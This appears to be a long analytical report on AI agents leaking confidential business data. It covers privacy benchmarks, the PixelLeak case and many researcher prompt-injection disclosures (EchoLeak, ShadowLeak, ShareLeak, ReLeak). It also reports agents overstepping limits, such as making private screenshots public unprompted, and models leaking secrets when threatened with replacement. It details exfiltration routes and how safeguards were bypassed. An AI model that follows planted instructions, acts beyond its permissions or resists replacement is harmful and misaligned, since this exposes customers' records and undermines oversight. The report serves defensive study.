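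The models in this test range from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5 (2025), and all have newer successors. It is unclear which model did worst, because the results list Grok-3 and an appendix lists Grok-4. The cases are harder than ordinary office work, since each contains four traps. On the other hand, the model that scored the messages disagreed with the majority of human markers on 43 of the items they checked (12%), and in 38 of those it had missed a leak.

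### Newer models

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on 265 scenarios in which a team shares an agent system. Each scenario ends in a decision, such as who should take on an IT job or whether a patient can go home. Some facts should affect the decision. Others look relevant but shouldn't count, or are private details attached to a useful fact. For example, the agent may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

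All the models had a strong instruction to protect privacy, but when a single agent could see everything, it still passed on between 19.3% (GPT-6 Astra) and 49.5% (Kimi-K2.5) of the facts it should have left out. The newer Kimi and GPT models did better than their predecessors. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most decisions right but still passed on 40.3%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with CI-Work's. Gupta and colleagues counted what the agent gathered before deciding, whether or not anyone outside saw it. They also ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as disclosed if it appeared in any run. The rates therefore measure how badly a model sorts information more than how often a company's customers would receive it.

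The clearest result is that the leak rate depended on the kind of fact. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts unrelated to the task appeared 0.2% of the time, private details attached to useful facts 35.7%, and misleadingly relevant facts 42.9%. The credit-risk note is an attached detail, because it sits beside the payment terms that A's invoice needs. A test that checked only for unrelated facts, such as the clerk's holiday, would make the wholesaler's agent look almost perfect.

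In a further test, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent each useful fact without the private detail, along with a label identifying what was private. Disclosures fell substantially. They consider this condition idealised because someone must know in advance which facts are appropriate to share. That is often unrealistic in office work, but less so for a monthly invoice. The wholesaler already knows that every invoice needs the payment terms and never the reasons for them, so it could store the two separately.

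Splitting the work among several agents, each able to see only one user's data, also reduced the average rate of improper disclosure, from 36.8% with a single agent to 19.0% when the agents messaged each other freely. But the agents also missed facts they needed. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the necessary facts as a single agent and 67.5% in the divided system. Adding private and shared memory recovered some of the missing facts for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also made more information accessible to the wrong users. The share of restricted facts exposed in this way rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%.

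### Comparison with human error

People over-share too. Email to the wrong recipient is among the most common incidents that British organisations report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator. Mail programs that complete addresses automatically make this mistake easy.

Such reports don't show whether agents are more careful than clerks. They count only the mistakes that organisations noticed and reported, and they omit how many messages staff sent, so they give no error rate. The agent tests do give rates, but for tasks that researchers deliberately filled with sensitive material. A fair comparison would give clerks and agents the same records and requests, and none of these studies did that.

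The studies asked people to judge what was appropriate to share, and they did not always agree. For CI-Work, three office workers with privacy training judged whether particular items were appropriate to send to the recipient. Any two of them disagreed on between 11.5% and 19% of the items. Some of the leaks in the benchmark would therefore have looked acceptable to a reasonable employee, though an email to A containing B's payment history clearly would not.

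### PixelLeak

In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported the largest documented case of agents over-sharing in real work. AI coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Glow is a security company that sells protection against such problems. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported the same totals in the trade press.

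The leaks began when a developer made an ordinary request, asking an agent to change how a program looked and attach before-and-after screenshots for the colleagues who review changes. People can attach images to a review through GitHub's website, but the agents used typed commands, which offered no way to do so. Many agents instead put the images in a public repository (a project folder that anyone can open) and linked to them from the private review.

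Some of the pictures contained financial records. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Images from a financial services firm showed its internal payments console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

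The manufacturer's security team had missed the leak because the images weren't in the company's GitHub account. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository under an employee's username. Glow also warns against relying on scanners alone, since they read text but not the contents of pictures.

At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for reviews. At several large organisations, the agent found the tool by itself. But some developers may have chosen it themselves, so agents may not be responsible for every image.

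Within a week, over a dozen agents at one software company had saved the workaround as a standard procedure for every development job. They went on to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features still weeks or months from release. A clerk might post a file in the wrong place once or twice before a colleague notices, but an agent that saves the mistake as a procedure repeats it at every opportunity, and other agents can copy it.

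PixelLeak involved programmers, but a billing agent could take a similar shortcut. If A's statement were too large to attach to an email, the agent could upload it to a public page and send A the link.

Agents can also do harm without an attacker in ways other than over-sharing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of such harm, but the total includes damage to companies' working systems, so it isn't a count of leaks.

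### Agents that decide to send data out

The developers in PixelLeak wanted to show their colleagues some screenshots, and the agents decided on their own to make the screenshots public. Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with a version of Minesweeper and Claude Code running the model Opus 5. The agent noted in its reasoning that the project was private and that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in the review. It concluded that the "only way" to meet all its requirements was to host the pictures elsewhere, and created a new public repository. It treated the project's privacy as a technical obstacle rather than a reason to ask the developer.

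An agent might also send records out against its company's wishes. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested for this by placing 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Some models leaked confidential information to a competitor when the company planned to replace them or its plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic had deliberately left the agents few other ways to reach their goals, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Those models are old, and the scenarios were far from normal office work. For a company that uses agents to send invoices, the Minesweeper agent is a more realistic example of the risk, because it had no conflict with its user and was only trying to finish the job.

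## Leaks caused by planted instructions

An agent that improvises to finish a job for its user may also improvise to carry out instructions that a stranger has planted in text it reads. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Since early 2025, security researchers have used it to extract customer records, emails and files from several widely used office products. There is much less evidence of criminals using it this way.

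### How an attack works

The attacks vary in detail, but most follow the same four stages:

1. An outsider puts text where the agent will read it, such as a mailbox, a web form or a folder of suppliers' invoices.
2. The agent retrieves the text while working on a normal request from its user.
3. Following the planted instructions, the agent gathers records that it has permission to read.
4. The agent sends the records out through an ordinary channel, such as an email reply or a request for a web page.

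Suppose a stranger emails the wholesaler's billing address with an apparent question about an invoice, and the message also contains instructions for the agent, perhaps in text that a person wouldn't notice. At the end of the month, the clerk asks the agent to check the mailbox for billing questions and then write customer A's cover email. The agent's search returns the stranger's message along with the genuine ones, which puts the planted instructions in the same context window as the clerk's request. The agent follows the planted instructions, looks up the payment histories of customer B and a dozen other shops, and lists them in its reply to the stranger. It then writes A's email correctly, so the clerk has no reason to suspect anything.

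The stranger never logged in to the wholesaler's systems, because the agent acted as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its own access. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. If the agent also processed suppliers' bills, the same attack could start with instructions in an invoice PDF.

### Email replies

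An agent that answers emails gives an attacker a simple way to get data out. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity attacked a simplified replica of a customer service agent, built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original with the same software, and Microsoft had shown it on YouTube as a leading example of what Copilot Studio could do. Zenity built the replica and connected it to Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

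The agent responded to every incoming email, no matter who sent it. Its job was to fill in missing details about the customer and forward the request to the right representative. Zenity's researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools, then used those names to ask for the contents. In reply to one email, the agent sent the full list of account managers and their customers, which had only about ten rows in the replica. In reply to another, it sent dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in a single message.

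The agent was meant to write emails and fill in the recipient's address, so the attack required no new ability. A rule letting it email only the company's own representatives would have kept these records inside the company.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a reward of $8,000. Sharbat inferred from Zenity's tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that screens incoming text for planted instructions. The fix blocked the emails Zenity had used, but Sharbat warned that differently worded ones would get through.

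Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report "sobering reading", although its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports and considers many of them overhyped. Zenity attacked only its own replica of McKinsey's agent, so the test doesn't show that the real agent ever leaked a client's data.

Attackers can also plant instructions through web forms. Sharbat advises companies to specify which email addresses can trigger an agent, but a form for new customers has to accept text from strangers. In April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* reported on two such attacks by the company Capsule Security. ShareLeak targeted Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's software for building agents.

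In ShareLeak, text entered in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, caused an agent to email customer data to an outside address. PipeLeak used a sales enquiry form that anyone could fill in without logging in. The agent treated text entered in the form as an instruction and emailed back details of other potential customers, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The wholesaler might well have a similar form for shops applying for a trade account. If its agent summarised the applications, an attacker could plant instructions in one without knowing anyone's email address.

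Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. During Capsule's test, a safety mechanism reportedly flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Data loss prevention software reportedly raised no alarm because the agent sent the email through an approved Outlook action. Claw Times, a minor news site, reported that the patch had not fully prevented such leaks, but Capsule's test may have taken place before the patch.

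Salesforce told reporters that it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. The second change is probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack. Salesforce had dealt with a similar problem in September 2025, when Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that this attack also entered through a sales form, in a description field with room for about 42,000 characters.

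### Images and web addresses

An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak confidential data by displaying an image or opening a web page whose address contains the data, as described earlier.

Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, demonstrated such a leak in 2025 with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but it reads their mailboxes, which anyone can email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions, and the employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email, picks out the most sensitive information in its context window and puts it in the address of an image. The employee's browser then requests the image automatically, which leaks the information.

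EchoLeak got past four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for planted instructions | The email read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images from Copilot's answers | The software didn't recognise every way of writing them |
| A list of websites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch pages from other sites |
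| References to the sources Copilot used | The planted text persuaded Copilot not to cite the email |

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context window, including emails, files, Teams messages and the earlier conversation. A long email covering many office topics was more likely to turn up in Copilot's searches, so the attacker didn't need to guess exactly what the employee would ask. Ravia knew of no setting or precaution that would have protected a customer. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks such attacks, noted on 11 June that Microsoft had rolled out a fix. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

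A list of approved websites also failed to protect users of Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes the flaw, which became public in January 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, planted text in one message caused the assistant to send out the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can store data sent to it in a web address, so the attacker could collect the emails in their own form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and issued a fix. Willison mentions no real victims.

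In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the company-wide search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack required one click on a link to Microsoft's genuine website (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as an instruction. Microsoft disabled images in Copilot's finished answers, but the browser displayed each answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested an image in the answer before the safeguard took effect. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, an approved site, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server.

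Taler's demonstration extracted the subject line of one email. A subject line can contain a one-time login code or a password reset notice, so this leak could let an attacker into an account. The search also covered calendars and company files, which might include salaries or unpublished earnings. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it. Taler reports no real thefts. The Next Web notes that Taler had found a similar one-click flaw, Reprompt, in the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft learned of that flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

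Even an agent's messages to its own user can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could email its user without asking for approval. The emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, loading an image could send its website a OneDrive download link contained in the image's address. These links are short enough to fit in most text fields and require no login, so anyone who receives one can download the whole file. If the file were the wholesaler's ledger, the attacker would get every customer's balance.

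### Requests from the vendor's servers

In most of the image attacks, the data left through the user's browser, where a company's security software might detect it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the data left directly from OpenAI's servers. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services.

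Radware, a security company, put two emails in a mailbox, one with planted instructions and one with an employee's name and address. A user then asked Deep Research for a report on the day's emails about a new employee process. Deep Research read both emails, added the employee's details to a web address on the attackers' server, and opened that address. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and the request did not pass through the employer's network.

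Radware's researchers needed several attempts to develop the attack. Deep Research identified the early emails as malicious, and later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers then got the model to disguise the personal details before it opened the address, so the software handling the request received nothing recognisable as personal. That version worked every time in repeated tests, but the tests covered only one carefully refined email and one product in mid-2025.

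Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware expected the same method to work through other connectors, such as those for shared drives, calendars and customer records, but demonstrated it only with Gmail. Radware described no thefts from real users.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the group that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. In all three, an employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves an outsider's email and follows the instructions in it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the data got out.

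The first attack again used an image address that Bing fetched. In the second, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, without the user opening the file. The third attack used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft's documentation said this tool could not contact outside servers, but the researchers got around the restriction.

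The file attack is especially relevant to companies whose agents write reports. Records might already have leaked by the time a clerk has opened a report, checked it carefully and decided not to send it.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code tool on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, all on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no real attacks that used these flaws. Its researchers had used AI agents to search for weaknesses, and attackers could do the same.

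### What the patches left in place

An agent is at risk from these attacks if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". By June 2025, he had seen such attacks on a dozen products.

| Attack | Product | Way in | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's test | Copilot Studio | Email | Email | April 2025 |
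| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image address | By June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Web address opened by OpenAI's servers | August 2025 |
| Superhuman | Superhuman | Email | Image address | By January 2026 |
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Email | January 2026 |
| PipeLeak | Agentforce | Public sales form | Email | By April 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that the user clicks | Image address | By June 2026 |
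| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image address, saved file or code tool | September to November 2026 |

Most of the fixes with published details blocked one route by which data could leave or one style of planted text. The products still read material from outsiders, because much of their purpose depends on it. An assistant has to read incoming mail to summarise it, and the wholesaler's agent has to read customers' questions to answer them.

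Attackers can sometimes reuse a route for leaking data that seemed closed. Ravia's 2025 account of EchoLeak included Copilot's list of approved image sites, which already contained Bing. The SearchLeak attack used Bing in 2026. Microsoft had fixed that attack by June, but Cato reported another route through Bing within about two months. Microsoft's patch may have fixed a different part of SearchLeak without changing how Bing fetches outside pages.

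The fix for ShareLeak came 52 days after the flaw was reported, and the fix for Zenity's flaw came after 62. ReLeak's Bing route took at least 87 days to fix, counting from the last date given for Cato's report. Anyone else who discovered one of these flaws before it was fixed could have used it, and customers would have had no warning.

The patches still made attacks harder. Simple attacks that once worked on Copilot now fail, so an attacker must find a new chain of flaws. SearchLeak needed three separate weaknesses, and Taler points out that fixing any one of them would have stopped it.

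This kind of patching helps an invoicing agent less. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the data left through features not meant to carry messages, so Microsoft could restrict them without making Copilot much less useful. The wholesaler's agent sends emails and invoices to outsiders as its main task. No vendor can remove this ability, so the wholesaler has to control which records go into each message and who receives it.

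Ravia proposes a more general way to recognise these attacks. An email from outside the company has low privileges, so it shouldn't be able to direct the model towards internal files. Ravia calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation", which closely resembles the confused deputy problem. A defence based on this rule would check where an instruction came from and which data it involved, without having to recognise suspicious wording. It would need to track those origins outside the model, since the model reads everything as one stream of text.

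### Evidence of real attacks

Nobody has publicly documented a large theft of records through an invoicing agent. The attacks above were demonstrations by researchers, none of whom reported a real victim.

Some descriptions make the record of these attacks look worse than it is. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack of that name the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means that the product was in use, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classifies Capsule's findings as an incident in which attackers exploited the flaws and caused harm. According to the entry, an AI model wrote that assessment, and the data actually left during Capsule's own test. Counting such entries as crimes would overstate how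 often these thefts happen.

The official record for ShareLeak also gives little sign of criminal use. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but an exploit prediction score of 0.00095, which is an estimated probability of about one in a thousand that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Microsoft had already patched ShareLeak when the record appeared, so the low estimate is unsurprising and is weak evidence about unpatched flaws in other agents.

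The confirmed leaks, described in earlier sections, had causes other than planted instructions. The fake Postmark package's own code copied emails, and the PixelLeak agents published screenshots without outside instructions. MITRE's "Realized" rating doesn't establish that planted instructions have caused a real leak, because it also covers malicious tools.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack leaves few traces and the user may get exactly the answer they asked for. The evidence that there were no victims is stronger for EchoLeak and ReLeak, since much of the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's servers, where the company could look for suspicious requests. A small wholesaler has no team to make such checks. If its agent had sent B's payment history to a stranger, the main evidence might be one more reply in the sent mail folder.

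Criminals also appear to be preparing to plant instructions. In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that people were developing and advertising tools for doing so. According to the summary in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), some services started at about $150 a month and produced malicious emails and PDFs, while others targeted calendar invitations and web pages. An attacker who bought such a service wouldn't need the skills of the researchers who found EchoLeak.

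Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF containing instructions for an agent to find Excel spreadsheets and send them out. An attacker could send the wholesaler such a file disguised as a supplier's invoice, and the wholesaler may well keep its customer balances in spreadsheets. Several of the techniques Proofpoint documented were still experimental, and it had not established that attackers were using them widely.

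## How often planted instructions succeed in tests

The demonstrations in the last section show that planted instructions can make an agent send out records, but not how often this happens. Security researchers publish the attempt that worked and seldom count the ones that failed. In a benchmark, many attempts are run against the same agent and the successes are counted. Published success rates range from zero to 100%, so a rate means little without details of the model, the task and the attacker.

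### How a test works

Many researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, or copy its design. They build a simulated environment with imitation tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and fill it with invented records. Some records have a gap where an attacker's text can go. They then write user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and planted goals, which are things an attacker might want, such as stolen card details. They run the agent on pairs of one user task and one planted goal.

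In the last section's example, where a stranger emails the wholesaler, the user task is to check the mailbox for billing questions, and the planted goal is to send customer B's payment history to the stranger.

AgentDojo has three scores:

- Benign utility = the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- Utility under attack = the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful
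- Attack success rate = the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted

The first two scores measure whether an agent is useful, because an agent that never opened an email would have an attack success rate of zero but couldn't answer any customers. If an agent answers every customer correctly but also sends B's history to the stranger, the run counts as a success for the attacker and not towards utility under attack, even though the agent completed its task.

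AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in office work, Slack, travel and banking. Its original leak cases covered only data from the source the attacker controlled, such as a security code that arrived by email. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) extended the banking tests to cover everything the agent had seen earlier in its task. This is closer to the wholesaler's problem, where the credit-risk note may already be in the context window when the agent opens the stranger's email.

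### Passwords and balances

Alizadeh and colleagues tested six models in June 2025, all of them now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 (70B) and Llama-4 (17B). Each model worked through AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and each task came with four different planted requests to email out the user's personal data. Most models followed the planted requests about 20% of the time, and Llama-4 followed them 40% of the time.

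These averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of data. When the attacker requested only a password, the attack failed every time on every model except Llama-4. When the attacker requested other details, such as the account balance and address, it succeeded 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attacker requested both, agents often sent the balance but refused to send the password. Two models did reveal the password when the attacker also requested one other detail, GPT-3.5 in three of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in two.

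Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to be careful with passwords. It evidently did not make them as careful with balances, and the wholesaler's confidential records, such as "settles within ten days", are much more like balances than passwords.

The success rate also depended on the user's task. Alizadeh and colleagues wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, and the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They succeeded more often when the user wanted account information or help with login details, and less often when the user wanted to transfer money. In the first kind of task, the agent is already looking up personal data, so a planted request to look up a little more fits in easily. This puts billing agents at risk, because a clerk wants the agent to look up a balance and email it to someone, and an attacker wants the same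 thing with a different balance and address.

On the original 16 tasks, two simple defences reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to zero. One was a detector that scanned tool results for planted instructions, and the other repeated the user's request after each tool call. On the 48 tasks, repeating the request lost most of its effect, while the detector kept the rate near zero but made the agent much less useful. Companies therefore have reason to be wary when a vendor reports a zero success rate from a small test.

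Alizadeh and colleagues tested fairly simple attacks with fixed wordings. The attack they call adaptive only picked the best of four wordings for each task, which raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Knowing the names of the user and the model raised the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%. A real attacker could learn the clerk's name from an old invoice email and keep rewriting the text after each failure.

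### Rates in financial work

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes a larger set of financial tests, with 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases, including loan applications, insurance claims and checks for money laundering. The agents could change the databases they worked with, so the researchers could check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. The scenarios contained 107 vulnerabilities, such as a way to get a fraudulent loan approved. The researchers attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, making 856 attack cases.

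Among the ten models tested, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. If a vulnerability counts as compromised when at least one of the eight techniques worked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, with 20.6% of vulnerabilities compromised, and Qwen3-Max again had the highest, with 86.0%.

Neither FinVault figure is a leak rate, because only 12% of the vulnerabilities involved leaked information. Most of the others involved broken rules or improper approvals. The attacks also arrived as requests to the agent, not as text hidden in a document, so FinVault is better evidence about a customer who argues with a support agent than about an invoice with hidden instructions.

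Across the ten models, attacks succeeded on average about 34% of the time in insurance scenarios and 17% in lending. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to insurers' greater discretion. Lenders apply fixed thresholds, but insurers interpret policies and make exceptions for urgent cases, which gives an attacker something to argue about. If this explanation is right, the wholesaler's agent is at more risk when it replies to a customer who disputes a bill than when it fills in an invoice.

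Yang and colleagues also tried three safety classifiers as a defence. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the ordinary business requests, which is more than most billing departments would accept.

A much smaller test did produce a leak between customers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for agents that buy things on a user's behalf and requires the user to approve each stage of a purchase with a digital signature. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping system on the protocol with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They then posed as a dishonest user and typed prompts meant to obtain other people's account data. The system disclosed another user's data in two of ten trials and began to look for it in three more. In one case it accepted the user's claim to be someone else.

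The planted instructions worked without a forged signature because the signatures prove that a user approved a purchase but don't control whose records the agent opens. In this system, the model determined whose data to fetch, rather than the login. A different system built on the same protocol might avoid this. Ten trials are very few, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

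The attacker in those trials was the user. Debi and colleagues also planted text in product descriptions. In all ten trials of this attack, the text moved a product to the top of the agent's recommendations but leaked nothing.

### Invoices and mailboxes in real applications

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark with 46 attack scenarios. It rates red-teaming services, which are programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The benchmark uses ten existing open-source applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant, partly because an imitation mailbox may lack the permission checks and confirmation steps of real software.

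Four such services attempted every scenario three times, for 552 runs in all. A separate program checked the evidence, such as the outgoing mail, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Each service succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of its runs, and together they succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios.

Several scenarios resemble the wholesaler's work:

| What the attacker wanted | Where the attack text went | Successful runs out of 12 |
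|---|---|---|
| An email assistant reveals secrets from earlier emails | Email | 11 |
| An email assistant reveals private reference material | Email | 1 |
| A shop's agent emails out store data | Invoices and notes | 0 |
| A buyer's agent emails out customer data | Product review | 0 |
| A banking assistant pays the attacker | Invoice note | 0 |

The email assistant and the banking assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, while the two shopping agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The shopping agents' better results may come from the model, the application or weak attacks, and these runs can't separate the three. Even if the 12 runs with zero successes were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true rate could be as high as 22%. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't mean the agent is secure.

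The invoice-note attack had no recorded successes, but it came close in one run. An attacker submitted an invoice from a supplier, Contoso Ltd, with instructions in the note. A user then asked the banking assistant to find the invoice and help pay it. The assistant chose the attacker as the payee, filled in the payment method and asked the user to confirm. The run ended there, with no payment, so it counted as a failed attack. The planted text had already misled the model, and only the confirmation step prevented the payment. The test didn't cover whether a busy clerk would have noticed the wrong name.

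Attackers who could converse with an agent had an advantage because they could send up to ten messages and read the replies, whereas an attacker who planted text in a document got one try. In one case study, a member of a group chat asked the group's assistant for figures from a confidential memo about a company takeover, which a second, private agent held. The assistant refused at first. The attacker then claimed that a project lead had approved the request and supplied a quotation as proof. The assistant accepted this without checking, asked the private agent for the figures without mentioning the dispute, and posted them in the group.

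In that scenario, the attack succeeded in only one of the 12 runs in the main evaluation. But the method would suit a customer of the wholesaler well. A's bookkeeper could write that the finance manager had agreed to share the credit review, and an agent that had refused twice might comply the third time.

### The developers' own figures

AI developers also test for prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They distinguish direct attacks, which the user types, from indirect attacks, which are contained in material that a tool returns. The stranger in the wholesaler example would be making an indirect attack.

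| Model | Date of figure | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% on the first attempt |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The OpenAI figures come from the company's own attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that a model called GPT-Red generated the direct attacks, about 0.05% of which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the later model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which implies the 2.87% above. In these tests, OpenAI's models resisted nearly all attempts by a user to override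 their rules, but the later model still followed instructions planted in third-party text in roughly one attempt in 35.

Anthropic's 0.41% is lower, but it applies to coding. Digital Applied (2026) contrasts it with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Overall, though, Anthropic described the new model's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It also reported that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with different safeguards, had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

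Results for coding may not carry over to other work. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same model was fairly easy to attack when it operated a computer through the screen. Handling invoices and email does not resemble either of these tasks very closely.

Anthropic's coding test used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, with 200 attempts per scenario. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks. That makes it a harder test than a list of fixed wordings, although it may not have tailored its text to each finished model. The success rates are still far below the 20% that fixed wordings achieved in 2025. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the fall is probably real progress.

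OpenAI and Anthropic have since published system cards for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* six days earlier. For Google, the closest evidence comes from outside tests of older models. These include the payment trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the FinVault tests, in which 23.6% of attempts succeeded against a preview version of Gemini Flash.

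### Repeated attempts

A rate of 1% or 3% sounds low, but sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts, or after 24 at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%. To keep it below 1% over 500 attempts, the wholesaler would need an agent that obeyed no more than about one attack in 50,000. The tests above that recorded no successes were far too small to establish a rate that low. Even an agent that obeyed 1% of attacks would have about a 13% chance of resisting 200 independent attempts in a row, as many as Opus 4.6 faced in the coding test. This is one argument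 for enforcing limits in ordinary software outside the model.

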